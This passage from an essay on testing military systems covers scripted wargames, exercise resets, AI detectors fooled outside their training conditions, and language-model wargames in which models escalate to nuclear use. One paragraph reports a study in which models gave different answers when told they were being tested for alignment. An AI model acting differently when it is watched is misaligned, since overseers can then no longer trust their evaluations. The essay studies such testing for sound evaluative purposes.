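These are good reasons to keep the exercise going, but they don't show that the ideas worked. The command could have let the paratroopers jump as training and reported that the simulated campaign had failed to open the way for the jump. Van Riper similarly wrote that the exercise could be presented only as a training event that had perhaps helped to develop some procedures.

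Van Riper was an interested party, and he calls his ratings subjective. He also could not see much of Blue's side. He criticised Blue for making almost no use of propaganda or public diplomacy, but control staff later told him that there had been plenty and that for some reason it had never reached him. His account of the limits on Red is more reliable, because he quotes the messages and the command conceded the main point. He also rated several limits as minor, including the three changes to the night rules, which he would probably have made more of if he had been writing purely out of anger.

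### What a scripted win is worth

Suppose an official thinks a new system is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and that a sound system wins 80 percent of free games while a faulty one wins 30 percent. If 1,000 such systems each played one game, the 500 sound ones would win 400 and the 500 faulty ones would win 150. Sound systems would account for 400 of the 550 wins, so after a win the official should be 73 percent confident that the system is sound.

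If exercise control ensures that the system wins, all 1,000 systems win, and 500 of them are sound. The official's estimate that a winning system is sound therefore stays at 50 percent. Repeating the exercise does not help, because sound and unsound systems alike win every scripted run.

A few other cases are useful, because most exercises are neither wholly free nor wholly scripted. In each, the official starts at 50 percent.

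| Kind of game | Sound system wins | Faulty system wins | Belief that it is sound after a win | Belief after a loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free play | 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| Control fixes a win in half the games, chosen at random | 90% | 65% | 58% | 22% |
| Rules heavily favour the system | 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |
| Rules heavily favour the enemy | 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |
| Control always fixes a win | 100% | 100% | 50% | No losses occur |

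The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true rates for any real weapon. But the pattern depends much less on them than on how differently sound and faulty systems would fare under the rules of that game. When the rules favour the system, we can learn much more from a loss than from a win. Blue's trouble at the islands on 5 August is informative for this reason, since it came after control had spent a week arranging matters in Blue's favour.

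The same reasoning applies when a test is unfair to the system. If the simulation gives the enemy weapons that almost nothing could stop, sound systems lose too, so a loss lowers the official's confidence only from 50 percent to 49. This is why the modelling fault of 27 July mattered. If correcting it had saved most of the fleet, the command could have learned little about its ideas from Van Riper's victory. The correction saved one ship, so the loss kept most of its weight as evidence, apart from the doubt about where the fleet had started.

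Even a loss in free play is not conclusive. A sound system loses one free game in five, so the official who sees one loss should still put the chance that the system is sound at 22 percent. The sensible response is to play again under the same rules and keep count of the losses.

The worst case for the official is an undisclosed script. Suppose the system loses a free game, control restarts play and arranges a victory, and the official hears only that the system won. The official assumes the win came in free play and arrives at an estimate of 73 percent, when the evidence supports 22 percent.

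### Resets and erased results

A brigade that loses its tanks on Monday can't learn much from Tuesday to Friday without them, so exercise control may bring destroyed units back. This is legitimate if control first records the loss and its cause, and then treats what follows as a new trial. Control erases a result if it changes the loss itself or uses the second result in place of the first.

A recent exercise comes close to the legitimate kind. About 3,500 American troops took part in Combined Resolve at Hohenfels, Germany, in April and May 2026, according to Meduza's *WSJ Ukrainian drone operators easily defeated US troops in military exercise* (2026). Most belonged to an armoured brigade from Texas. Drone crews from Ukraine's 412th Nemesis Regiment reinforced the opposing force. An observer could award a drone a "kill" when it hovered over a vehicle or came close enough. In August the Wall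 Street Journal reported that the Ukrainians had scored kills so fast that American units had to re-enter as new ones for training to continue, according to Salinas's *American Tanks and Soldiers Overwhelmed by Ukrainian Drones in War Games*. The organisers brought units back in this way repeatedly, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *WSJ Ukrainian drones overwhelm US unit during exercise*.

The brigade's commander and six of his officers wrote up the losses despite the resets, and the Army's journal *Military Review* published their analysis on 15 October. Bosnic (2026) summarises it in *Гибельный изъян* (roughly, "A Fatal Flaw"), a commentary hostile to the United States. According to his summary, the officers found that jamming gave some protection within zones about two kilometres across but did nothing against drones guided through a fibre-optic cable. They also reported that resupply took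 twice as long after the brigade cut its radio traffic and switched off equipment that could give away its position.

The brigade also used more than 700 drones of its own, and the information from them overwhelmed its headquarters. This is a good argument for resets. If control had ended the exercise when the brigade first lost, the officers would have learned that Ukrainian drones are dangerous, which they presumably suspected already, but they might not have discovered the problem in their own headquarters.

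The public loss figures are easy to misread, however. *Combined Resolve 26-07* (Dimitratos, 2026) reports that the brigade lost 70 percent of its personnel and equipment in the first 72 hours. Bosnic takes a similar figure to mean that drones caused more than 70 percent of the brigade's losses, which is a different claim. If a force of 100 vehicles loses 40, 28 of them to drones, then drones caused 70 percent of the losses but destroyed 28 percent of the force. Resets also affect the count, because a vehicle that is returned to the exercise and destroyed three times can count as one loss or three. A claim that the Ukrainians eliminated a whole brigade could therefore mean that every vehicle was destroyed once, or that some were destroyed several times and others never were.

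The improvement is hard to measure too. An Army official told the Journal that the troops got better over two weeks at dispersing, hiding and jamming. But halfway through, the Ukrainians switched sides to help the Americans. Later losses may have fallen because the troops had learned, or because they now had the better drone crews.

One of the company commanders at Hohenfels disputes the word "drubbing". In *My unit took on Ukraine's 'Nemesis' drone hunters. Here's what really happened*, Watson (2026) writes that his company's first mission was to prepare a defence, whereas the Journal described an American attack. He also says that the company lacked the anti-drone equipment it would have wanted. Both accounts could be accurate, since a brigade gives its companies different missions. But to judge what the exercise showed about American armour, a reader needs to know which mission produced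 which losses and what weapons the defenders had. Control should record both before it restarts play.

Sandboxx's *American brigade got destroyed by Ukrainian drone operators in exercise* (2026) argues that such a defeat is a sign of health, because an armed force has to see its gaps before it can close them. That seems right for Hohenfels, where the defeated officers published their own account, but it would not apply in the same way to Millennium Challenge. Joint Forces Command legitimately needed a working fleet after 27 July, and could have recorded the expert's losses before refloating the ships. Instead, control entered a smaller number of losses as though it were the result, and the expert's count was kept in a secret report.

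The older story people usually tell about erased results concerns the Battle of Midway, where the Japanese navy lost four aircraft carriers in June 1942. In the U.S. Naval Institute's version, several carriers were sunk in a Japanese wargame before the battle, but the umpires cancelled the sinkings because the officers who had planned the operation were offended.

The lesson of this story may be too neat. The best-known detailed account comes from a 1950s book by two Japanese naval officers, Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya. In their telling, American land-based bombers scored nine hits in the game and sank two carriers. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, who presided, cut the hits to three, which left one carrier sunk, and that carrier then reappeared in a game about a later operation. Historians are wary of Fuchida. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully argued in *Shattered Sword* (2005) that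 his account of the battle itself was wrong on important points.

Ugaki's ruling may also have been reasonable. In the real battle, land-based bombers hit no Japanese carriers, and dive bombers from American carriers did the fatal damage. The game had therefore made the land-based bombers, whose hits he reduced, too effective. Returning the sunk carrier for a later game could have been an ordinary reset if the planners had first considered what its loss meant for the coming operation. The navy went ahead with the plan anyway. If the story is broadly true, the ruling on the dice was less of a mistake than how little the planners did about a warning that their carriers were vulnerable.

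### How an outsider can recognise scripting

Before an exercise begins, an outsider can often see the pressure to script it. If paratroopers will land on the ninth day whatever happens, and the scenario requires the enemy's air defences to be down by then, the organisers will have to remove those defences even if the attacking side fails to destroy them. If the published aims of a test include no result that would count against the system, it is probably a demonstration, even if its organisers call it an experiment.

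The rules for the opposing force deserve more attention than its size. A force with a thousand drones is a weak test if it must announce its attacks and stop at 9 p.m. Some limits are needed for safety, such as a ban on jamming the frequencies that civilian aircraft use. But a safety rule normally applies to both sides. A rule that lets Blue attack but forbids Red to do so has another purpose. The organisers should be able to justify it, ideally with an explanation they wrote before they knew which side was winning.

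Changes to the results are even more revealing, because honest corrections should sometimes help each side. If ten corrections were independent and equally likely to favour either side, the chance that all ten would favour the same one would be about one in 500. In practice, corrections often share a cause, such as a single faulty model, so an outsider should ask about causes before treating the pattern as proof. The most useful evidence to request is the simulation's original output alongside the result that control announced. Van Riper's table of ships is damaging because it includes both.

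A long unbroken run of victories should also arouse suspicion. A force that wins 80 percent of its unscripted games has only an 11 percent chance of winning ten in a row, and about a 1 percent chance of winning twenty. Such a run means that the force is nearly unbeatable, that its opponents are weak, or that someone is helping it. Planners of training exercises usually arrange a victory and say so openly, so the suspicion applies mainly when officials cite the wins as evidence that a system works.

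Official publicity is a poor guide to whether an exercise was restarted. The US military released a photograph from Hohenfels dated 24 April 2026, during the days when, by Dimitratos's account, the brigade was taking its worst losses. The caption of *Combined Resolve 26-07 Unmanned aerial vehicles neutralization* (2026) describes soldiers planning operations against drones. The title and caption are accurate, but they don't show how the planning turned out. To learn that, an outsider should ask how many times exercise control returned units to play, and what the score was before the first time.

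It also helps to find out who was making the enemy's decisions on the last day. In August 2002 the press reported that Van Riper had quit partway through, while he wrote in his own report that the director bypassed him from 29 July. Either way, the person whose job was to beat Blue was no longer deciding what Red did. A commander who loses that job has reasons to exaggerate, as does a company commander whose unit newspapers have just reported as the loser. Their accounts are still useful, especially when they name a time, an order and the person who gave it, because exercise control can check those details against its own messages.

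## Testing an autonomous system under conditions in which it can fail

An opposing force can have complete freedom and still leave an AI fault undiscovered. Its commander wants to beat the other side's troops and will use the fastest way to do it, which may never expose a particular machine's weak point. An exercise in the Californian desert in July can't show that a drone's software confuses snow-covered trucks with buildings, however skilled the opposing force is. Someone has to include the triggering condition in the test, usually before anyone knows what the fault is.

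### Two detectors outside their training

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes a test of a robot designed to detect people in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). The robot was being developed by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research. DARPA's team spent six days with a group of Marines improving the algorithm, according to Business Insider. The Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight of them tried to touch it without being detected.

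The DARPA robot detected none of the Marines in the test, according to Inquirer's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid in a cardboard box and giggled all the way, and another carried branches and pretended to be a tree. The developers had built the algorithm to detect humans walking, according to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*.

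The Marines exposed the weakness almost as soon as they played a game whose only aim was to beat the machine, after six days of helping the developers had not revealed it. The story is one witness's recollection, and it can't be used to estimate a failure rate for ordinary use because the Marines picked the approaches they thought would work. But it is good evidence that people who know nothing about algorithms can find a fault quickly when asked to.

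The US Air Force had a similar surprise with target-recognition software. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental program that first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was then accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson says in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

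Simpson gave the 90 percent in that headline as the algorithm's confidence in its own answers, though people often misread it as a measured accuracy. The gap between that figure and the actual accuracy of 25 percent worried him more than the low accuracy did. An operator who trusted the confidence figure would expect 10 wrong answers in every hundred and get 75.

The trial also changed both the angle and the number of missiles, so the result doesn't show which caused the trouble. Testing a single missile from above and several missiles at a slant would have separated their effects. Simpson blamed the training data, which is hard to fix because armed forces have plenty of overhead imagery but few pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from other angles. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images, but these have the same problem if they leave out the conditions that matter.

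Later figures suggest that the weakness outlasted that experiment. Military Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, on Maven, the Pentagon's main system for finding objects in imagery. Human analysts identified 84 percent of objects correctly and Maven about 60 percent, but Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are too old to describe the software of late 2026, and they come from a different task than Simpson's, but they show why a single average is a poor guide. A system that scored 90 percent on clear images and 30 percent on bad ones would also average 60 if the test had equal numbers of each.

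### Choosing the conditions

Weather and terrain are among the hardest test conditions to arrange, because testers cannot change a range's climate. They affect planning software as well as cameras. In the US Air Force's DASH experiment, AI tools proposed ways to attack targets. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes an official's example of an error, in which the software might match an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for cloud. A test held only under clear skies would not have revealed this error.

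Testers can usually predict that jamming will cut the radio link. They need to learn what the machine does next, because a drone that turns for home poses a different risk from one that continues its attack. Timing also matters, because a vehicle that will not start without satellite navigation may behave well if the jammer is on from the beginning, but badly if the signal disappears halfway across a river. False signals can be worse than missing ones, since a vehicle that receives a plausible but wrong position may not detect the error.

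Decoys can lead a system to attack something worthless, while disguises can lead it to miss a real target, such as a soldier hiding in a box. Testers have to count both false alarms and missed targets, because a detector that raised the alarm at every moving object would have caught all eight Marines but been useless to a sentry. The choice of decoys can determine the result of a test, which is why critics of American missile defence have argued about it for decades.

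Unfamiliar behaviour is harder to plan for, since the planners have to think of something the developers didn't. One way to test software that gives advice is to change a well-known story. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes Napoleonic wargames with AI players in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, took this as a sign that the model was reproducing history. A planning tool that scores well on a copy of a famous battle may be doing the same, and testers can find out by altering the scenario until the historical answer is wrong.

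The number of possible bad interactions grows much faster than the number of machines. Ten drones form 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and 50 drones form 1,225. Rules about what the machines may tell each other can matter as much as the machines themselves. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, played games of strategic rivalry. In the basic version, 65 percent of games ended in conflict. That fell to 42.5 percent when the players could communicate and rose to 100 percent when the game had a fixed end. These were text games, so the percentages don't carry over to a swarm of drones, but tests should still vary the communications between machines as deliberately as their number.

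Developers are most tempted to leave untrained users out of a test, because their own engineers know which outputs to distrust and get much better results. The mistakes in the DASH plans were subtle, and Breaking Defense (2025) notes that subtle errors take more expertise to correct. A lieutenant in a first week with the software might approve the infrared weapon under the cloud, which an experienced planner might catch. Operational tests already call for ordinary users, but those users should have only the training that troops will receive. Testers should also have similar people do the job without the AI because, as a National Academies study of Air Force testing points out, users will judge the new system against the performance they had before it.

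### Trials under deliberate attack

Some armed forces sponsor trials in which specialists attack the machine. In autumn 2023 the AUKUS security partners (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States) held one, called Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment (TORVICE), at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia. Unarmed British and American robotic vehicles simulated missile launchers and other uncrewed vehicles. Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare and lasers and interfered with their navigation, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024).

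This design is sound in one important respect. The people attacking the vehicles came from a different country than the people who supplied them, so they had less reason to go easy. The trial was also meant "to identify and resolve vulnerabilities", according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, and a failed mission can serve that aim.

The public learned much less from the TORVICE trial than the scientists did. The three governments announced it on 5 February 2024, according to Army Technology, some months after it took place. The UK government says that the vehicles carried out "a large number of missions", such as scouting a route, and that the outcomes will make the systems more resilient. Neither statement reports how many missions failed, which attack did the most harm, or whether a vehicle that lost track of its position stopped or kept driving. The trial is therefore evidence that armed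 forces can and do test autonomous vehicles under attack, but the published statements contain almost nothing about how well the vehicles withstood it.

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which dates from 2025, aims to build a model red team that can assess AI-enabled military systems by combining attacks on the AI itself with physical, cyber and electronic attacks. Combining them is sensible because an enemy would not limit itself to one method at a time. However, the programme's goals are not evidence of how often the red team wins.

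### Language models as wartime decision-makers

Academic wargames are the best source of detailed public numbers on how military decisions by AI go wrong. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a language model govern eight invented nations. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another language model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (one neutral, one beginning with an invasion and one beginning with a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

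All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly. GPT-3.5 averaged about one nuclear action per simulation. GPT-4-Base, which lacks the training that makes commercial models follow instructions and avoid harm, averaged about 20. Its justification for one attack included the words "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear action in 30 simulations each.

Newer models were no more peaceful in a harsher game. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Across 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concessions available.

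For a tester, the most useful result is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne's percentages imply one of six open-ended games and all eight games with a deadline. An evaluator who had run only the open-ended games would have judged GPT-5.2 to be the cautious model. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because a rule that simulated accidents raised its chosen action to that level.

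Many readers know this study for tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) repeats that figure. In his main results, Payne gives 95 percent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals. He reports tactical use separately for each model, at between 64 and 86 percent of the games it played. The figures are compatible if the 95 percent counts every game in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, but the per-model rates describe a model's behavior better.

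*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses separate scenarios instead of a continuous game so that it can test models at a larger scale. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike between 8 and 23 percent of the time, and a strike less than 2 percent of the time.

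The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once could not tell whether the model would give a different answer on another run.

### How much depends on the wording

Critics object that such results depend on how the researchers wrote the prompts and built the game, and there is a lot of evidence for this. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral scenario of Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B. They used fewer than 50 words of a roughly 1,800-word prompt to ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted, which cut the average escalation score by 57 percent. Nearly eliminating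 the randomness of the model's answers cut the score by 48 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature.

League and Dawson found that the players' goals had a similar effect. Two AI-run states in a border dispute avoided war, and did so again when one side received extra nuclear weapons. When the designers instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, it used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't say which difference from Payne's game mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one fixed model, varying the goals and the menu separately, which would cost little and answer much of that question.

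The language a model reasons in can also affect its choices. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives a model one decision, at the end of a crisis in which only its own side has nuclear weapons and a launch always wins. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended the strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. But in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate of nuclear choices for only three of the eight models, by at most about eight percentage points. Changing the country made more difference, with the rate averaging 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States.

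Panda and Reddie make a deeper objection. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game between language models shows how language models behave, not how people do. They suspect that the models escalate because they learned from books that dwell on threats and resolve. Other researchers' games have also been less alarming. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes AI simulations that mostly ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining. Panda and Reddie's objection is a serious problem for someone who wants to predict a human president, but someone deciding whether to give a model to a military staff needs to study the model itself.

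The tester should treat a model's sensitivity to wording as a finding about the model. If 50 carefully chosen words in a prompt can halve escalation, careless wording may increase it, and in a crisis a tired officer will be writing the prompts. A test should include prompts that such officers really write, including badly worded ones.

Language models, unlike other autonomous systems, can respond differently when told that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, while varying the chance of success, public support, casualties and cost. Half of the prompts began with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence lowered the average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, with a decrease in all 20 models.

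The sentence mentioning the test also changed which factor had the largest effect on the models' answers. Without it, that factor was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12. This does not prove that any model was deceptive, and few evaluators announce a real test so bluntly. But an evaluator who mentions the test may be measuring a different decision rule from the one the system will follow when troops use it. Rivera and colleagues had instead told their models that the actions would have real-world consequences.

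### Why academics published what armed forces might not

The researchers who ran these games had little to lose from a bad result because they had no programme to defend. A paper in which a model starts a nuclear war also gets much more attention than one in which it calls for talks. These incentives are roughly the opposite of a programme office's, so the published studies probably lean towards alarming results.

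Concealing the results would not have worked, because anyone can buy access to a commercial model and run the test again. Rivera and colleagues released their code and data, so Elbaum and Panter could rebuild the game with another model, and they reached a more optimistic conclusion. The scenarios also contained nothing secret, whereas a list of the attacks that stopped a real vehicle at Cultana would help an enemy.

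Companies can be open under the same conditions. When Rivera and colleagues wrote, the AI company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had announced a project on language models in wargames. A Stanford HAI brief on the research said it was unclear whether such results would become public. The two organisations later produced the nuclear benchmark, released its scenarios and answers, and publicised it in Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). Scale works for the US government, but none of the eight models in the benchmark is its own, so their bad answers did it little harm.

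This openness doesn't extend to the systems that matter most, because outsiders can't buy access to the version of a model on a classified network. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the plain versions they tested, and needs a separate test.

### What a clean record allows

The 30 simulations in which GPT-4 took no nuclear action sound reassuring, but like 30 perfect intercepts at Falcon Peak, they allow a true failure rate of almost one in ten. The calculation is short. If a system fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of 30 runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The usual 95 percent limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would happen only one time in 20:

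1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

When a system completes every test run without failing, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of runs. The limit is 26 percent after ten runs, about 5 percent after 60, and 1 percent after about 300. Elbaum and Panter's de-escalation prompt eliminated nuclear actions in ten simulations, but that result is still compatible with a nuclear action in one simulation out of four.

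The upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. Suppose a drone completes 30 missions without a failure, 25 in clear conditions and five under jamming. The limit for jamming alone is 45 percent, because it rests on only five missions. The limit for snow is 100 percent, because the drone flew no missions in snow. GPT-4's 30 simulations likewise covered only three scenarios, ten times each, and none of the scenarios resembled Payne's deadlines.

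Repetition also can't remove a flaw that every run shares. League and Dawson compare such repetition to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Thirty flights by one drone with one expert operator on one afternoon provide much less evidence than 30 independent trials. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, accordingly argues that wargames can expose failures in language models but can't serve as the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

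Trying every combination of conditions soon becomes impossible. Six conditions that are each either present or absent make 64 combinations, before any repeats. Engineers who test software often settle for covering every pair, on the theory that most faults need only one or two triggers. That takes surprisingly few runs:

| Run | Bad weather | Jamming | Disguise | Odd behaviour | Several machines | New users |
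| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

For any two columns, these six runs include all four possibilities: both conditions, either one alone, and neither. Repeating the set five times takes 30 runs. If a fault appears half the time when, say, jamming coincides with new users, the testers have at most about a 3 percent chance of missing it. If they spent all 30 runs on the easy conditions in the first row, they would never see it.

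The plan never combines bad weather, disguise and odd behaviour, so it will miss a fault that appears only when all three occur together. A failure in the fourth run could have any of four causes, and the testers will need extra runs to separate them, as the Air Force did with its missiles. The planner also has to choose a specific disguise, and if that is a camouflage net, the testers will not learn whether a cardboard box would fool the system.

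Testers should therefore reserve some runs for people who are free to attack the machine however they like. A planner with 40 runs might use 30 for the table of planned conditions and give the other ten to a squad of Marines told to beat the system. If the squad succeeds eight times, the testers have eight failures to investigate. They should exclude all ten runs from the estimated failure rate, because the squad will have sought out the conditions in which the machine does worst.

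## How failures are scored and written down

The officials who decide what to do about a failure have seldom seen it happen. They depend on an observer who makes a note in the field, an analyst who checks the note against the machine's data, a scorer who decides whether the failure counts, and a staff officer who writes the summary. Any of them can change how the officials understand the failure without writing anything false.

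### From the desert to the summary

At Project Convergence Capstone 6 in July 2026, Sergeant Ramontez Bennett flew the Bolt-M, a small attack drone from Anduril. He had to keep it moving while he searched for targets because "the longer you keep it around in the air, it's gonna overheat", he says in DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn*. Anduril's staff had given the soldiers a "cheat sheet" on what to do when the drone overheated.

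An observer is usually the first to write about such a failure. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that the exercise had over 100 assessors in the field, or about one for every hundred participants, so they must have missed a lot. A useful note would include the air temperature, how long the drone had hovered and what the crew did next. A note such as "Drone overheated, crew landed" may be accurate, but nobody can use it later to tell whether the cooling or the flying was at fault.

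A system's logs record times, temperatures and lost connections more reliably than people remember them. The Army Test and Evaluation Command told DefenseScoop that when a soldier reports a buggy application, its evaluators search the system's digital logs for the reason. But a log contains only what the designers chose to record, and it can't explain why a flight didn't take place. One team of scouts tried to carry 11 drone batteries to an observation post on its first day, found this exhausting, and settled on two. The log would show at most that the drone flew less, so someone who was there would have to report that 11 batteries were too heavy to carry up the hill.

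Someone then has to score the failure by deciding whether it counts and what to blame. For formal reliability tests, the US Army writes failure definitions and scoring criteria in advance, but an experiment may not have criteria this exact. A scorer could blame the Bolt-M's cooling, blame Bennett for letting it hover, or decide that the heat exceeded the drone's limits and exclude the run. The cheat sheet makes it easier to blame Bennett, because a scorer can ask whether the sergeant followed its instructions for overheating and may then treat a fault in the drone as operator error.

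Scorers who haven't agreed on definitions can score the same event differently. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat*, a page of news reports with AI-written labels, includes two Taiwanese stories with the same headline about crashes of Anduril's Altius drone. One is labeled an "incident" because the drones malfunctioned, and the other a "hazard" because nobody had yet been harmed. Both labels are defensible, but a count of incidents would include only one of the stories.

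The after-action review comes next. Under the US Army's 1993 guide to these reviews, the soldiers work out for themselves what went wrong. This works well for training, but it biases the discussion when the problem is equipment. The people in the room can change their own behaviour by the next morning but can't redesign a drone, so they naturally talk about what the crew should do differently. "Keep it moving" is good advice for Bennett's next flight, but if it is the only record that survives, the overheating is recorded as a tip for users rather than as a fault.

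A workaround can remove a failure from the data. In DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), Major General Patrick Ellis, who commanded the division in the exercise, describes soldiers who laid T-shirts soaked in iced water over hot antennas, after which the antennas worked. A scorer who checks only whether the radio link was up will record a success, so the observer has to record the workaround.

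Whoever writes the summary has to leave out most of this detail, and the qualifications are the easiest part to drop. *Army Modernization* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the test command's report on a smaller trial of the Army's new command network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), in January and February 2026. The test command concluded that the network's means of moving data, "while not stressed to the fullest capacity, were resilient and effective". A briefer with one slide might keep only "resilient and effective" and omit that the trial had not tested the network at full capacity.

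Official spokesmen often put the good news first. After an incident with Anduril's Ghost X drone at an exercise in Germany, an Army spokesman said that the drone had shown "strong performance in cold, high-altitude, and hot-weather environments", according to Reuters reporting reproduced by LexisNexis. He added that units had identified areas to improve, particularly "power management in extreme cold". Both statements may be accurate, but someone who reads only the first will think the drone has no problems in the cold.

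### Fourteen failures in forty runs

Suppose a drone attempts 40 missions and fails 14 of them, a failure rate of 35 percent. The scorers attribute six failures to operator error and four to invalid runs, in which something outside the test went wrong, such as a power cut at the range. They drop all ten, which leaves four failures in 30 runs, or 13 percent. If the Army required a rate below 20 percent, the drone now passes instead of failing, even though the logs are unchanged.

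| What the scorers do | Failures | Runs | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count everything | 14 | 40 | 35% |
| Drop the four invalid runs | 10 | 36 | 28% |
| Drop the invalid runs and the six operator errors | 4 | 30 | 13% |
| Drop the invalid runs, and count the operator errors as successes for the machine | 4 | 36 | 11% |

Scorers are right to drop a run when its result has nothing to do with the question being tested. At Project Convergence, five small drones flying as a group had to turn back because three Black Hawk helicopters carrying senior Army officials entered the same airspace. This account comes from ifeng's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026) (roughly, "US forces race towards AI war: have they dropped offline?"), a Chinese retelling of a Wall Street Journal article. It would be unfair to count that flight against the drones' reliability, but the flight still belongs in any report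 on whether drones and helicopters can share airspace, which they will have to do in a war.

Scorers may look for invalid runs only among the failures, because few people question a success. But a successful flight through "jamming" is also invalid if the enemy's jammer never switched on. In the example, the scorers threw out four of the 14 failures. If the same share of the 26 successes were invalid, they should throw out about seven of those too. That would leave ten failures in 29 runs, or 34 percent, close to the original 35 percent.

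Scorers may exclude more failures than successes without cheating, because a problem such as a power cut can make a run fail but can't make one succeed. But scorers can't know whether their exclusions are fair unless they have also examined the successes.

Whether to drop the operator errors depends on who will use the number. An engineer measuring how often the motor fails should exclude a crash in which the pilot flew into a hill, but a commander estimating how many missions will succeed should count it, because pilots will keep making such errors. The six errors in the example amount to 15 percent of the runs, and soldiers will probably make mistakes at least as often under fire.

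A commander should exclude such errors only if something will prevent them before the drone is used in combat. The testers may have handed out the wrong manual, for instance, or given the operators an hour of training when troops will get a week. Even then, the lower figure is a prediction, which the testers can check by training the operators properly and flying the six missions again.

Exclusions also leave less evidence. The usual 95 percent interval for four failures in 30 runs is about 4 to 31 percent, so the drone that passed could easily have a true failure rate well above the 20 percent limit. A reader who sees only "13 percent" can't know how wide that interval is, or that 10 of the original 40 runs were excluded.

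### The Navy's drone boats in 2025

An accident during a US Navy test on 23 June 2025 shows how much the label "operator error" can leave out. A support boat was towing an uncrewed boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat. The captain fell into the water but was unhurt. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), a person had sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

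A scorer could correctly attribute the towing incident to operator error, but a boat that will start its engine under tow because of one mistaken command also has a design problem. An engineer could probably fix that problem more reliably than a trainer could eliminate mistaken commands. *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (Dawn, 2025) reports that a person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had both contributed. If the scoring form allows only one cause, the record will omit either the operator error or the design problem.

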